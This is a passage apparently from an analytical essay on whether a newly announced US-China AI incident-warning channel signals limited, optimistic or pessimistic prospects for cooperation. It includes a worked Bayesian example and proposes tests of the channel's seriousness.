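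The record fits the view that cooperation would be limited and must be prepared slightly better than it fits the optimistic or pessimistic view. The governments chose warnings, the least demanding form of active cooperation, while they kept their technology to themselves and went on competing. Optimists can point out that the two governments agreed on a channel about ten weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, which suggests that a frightening incident can lead to agreement quickly. However, the governments had been considering an AI dialogue since at least May, so the incidents may only have sped up the agreement. Pessimists can reply that the announcement required no sacrifice, and that neither government has yet shown that it will send a warning that embarrasses it.

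A hypothetical example shows how little such evidence can settle. Suppose someone starts by thinking the three views equally likely. They judge that a channel announced but not yet visibly working had an 80 per cent chance of appearing if the limited view is right, 60 per cent if the pessimists are right, and 50 per cent if the optimists are. After seeing such a channel, they should give the pessimists' view a probability of about 32 per cent, the optimists' about 26 per cent, and the limited view about 42 per cent, which makes it the most likely of the three but still more likely to be wrong than right.

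It would be stronger evidence of cooperation if the governments had named the people who would answer, exchanged test messages and discussed the July attack, since these steps would take some effort and a little trust. The hardest test would come if an American system damaged China first while the trade truce was falling apart, because Washington would have to admit what had happened and Beijing would have to reply.
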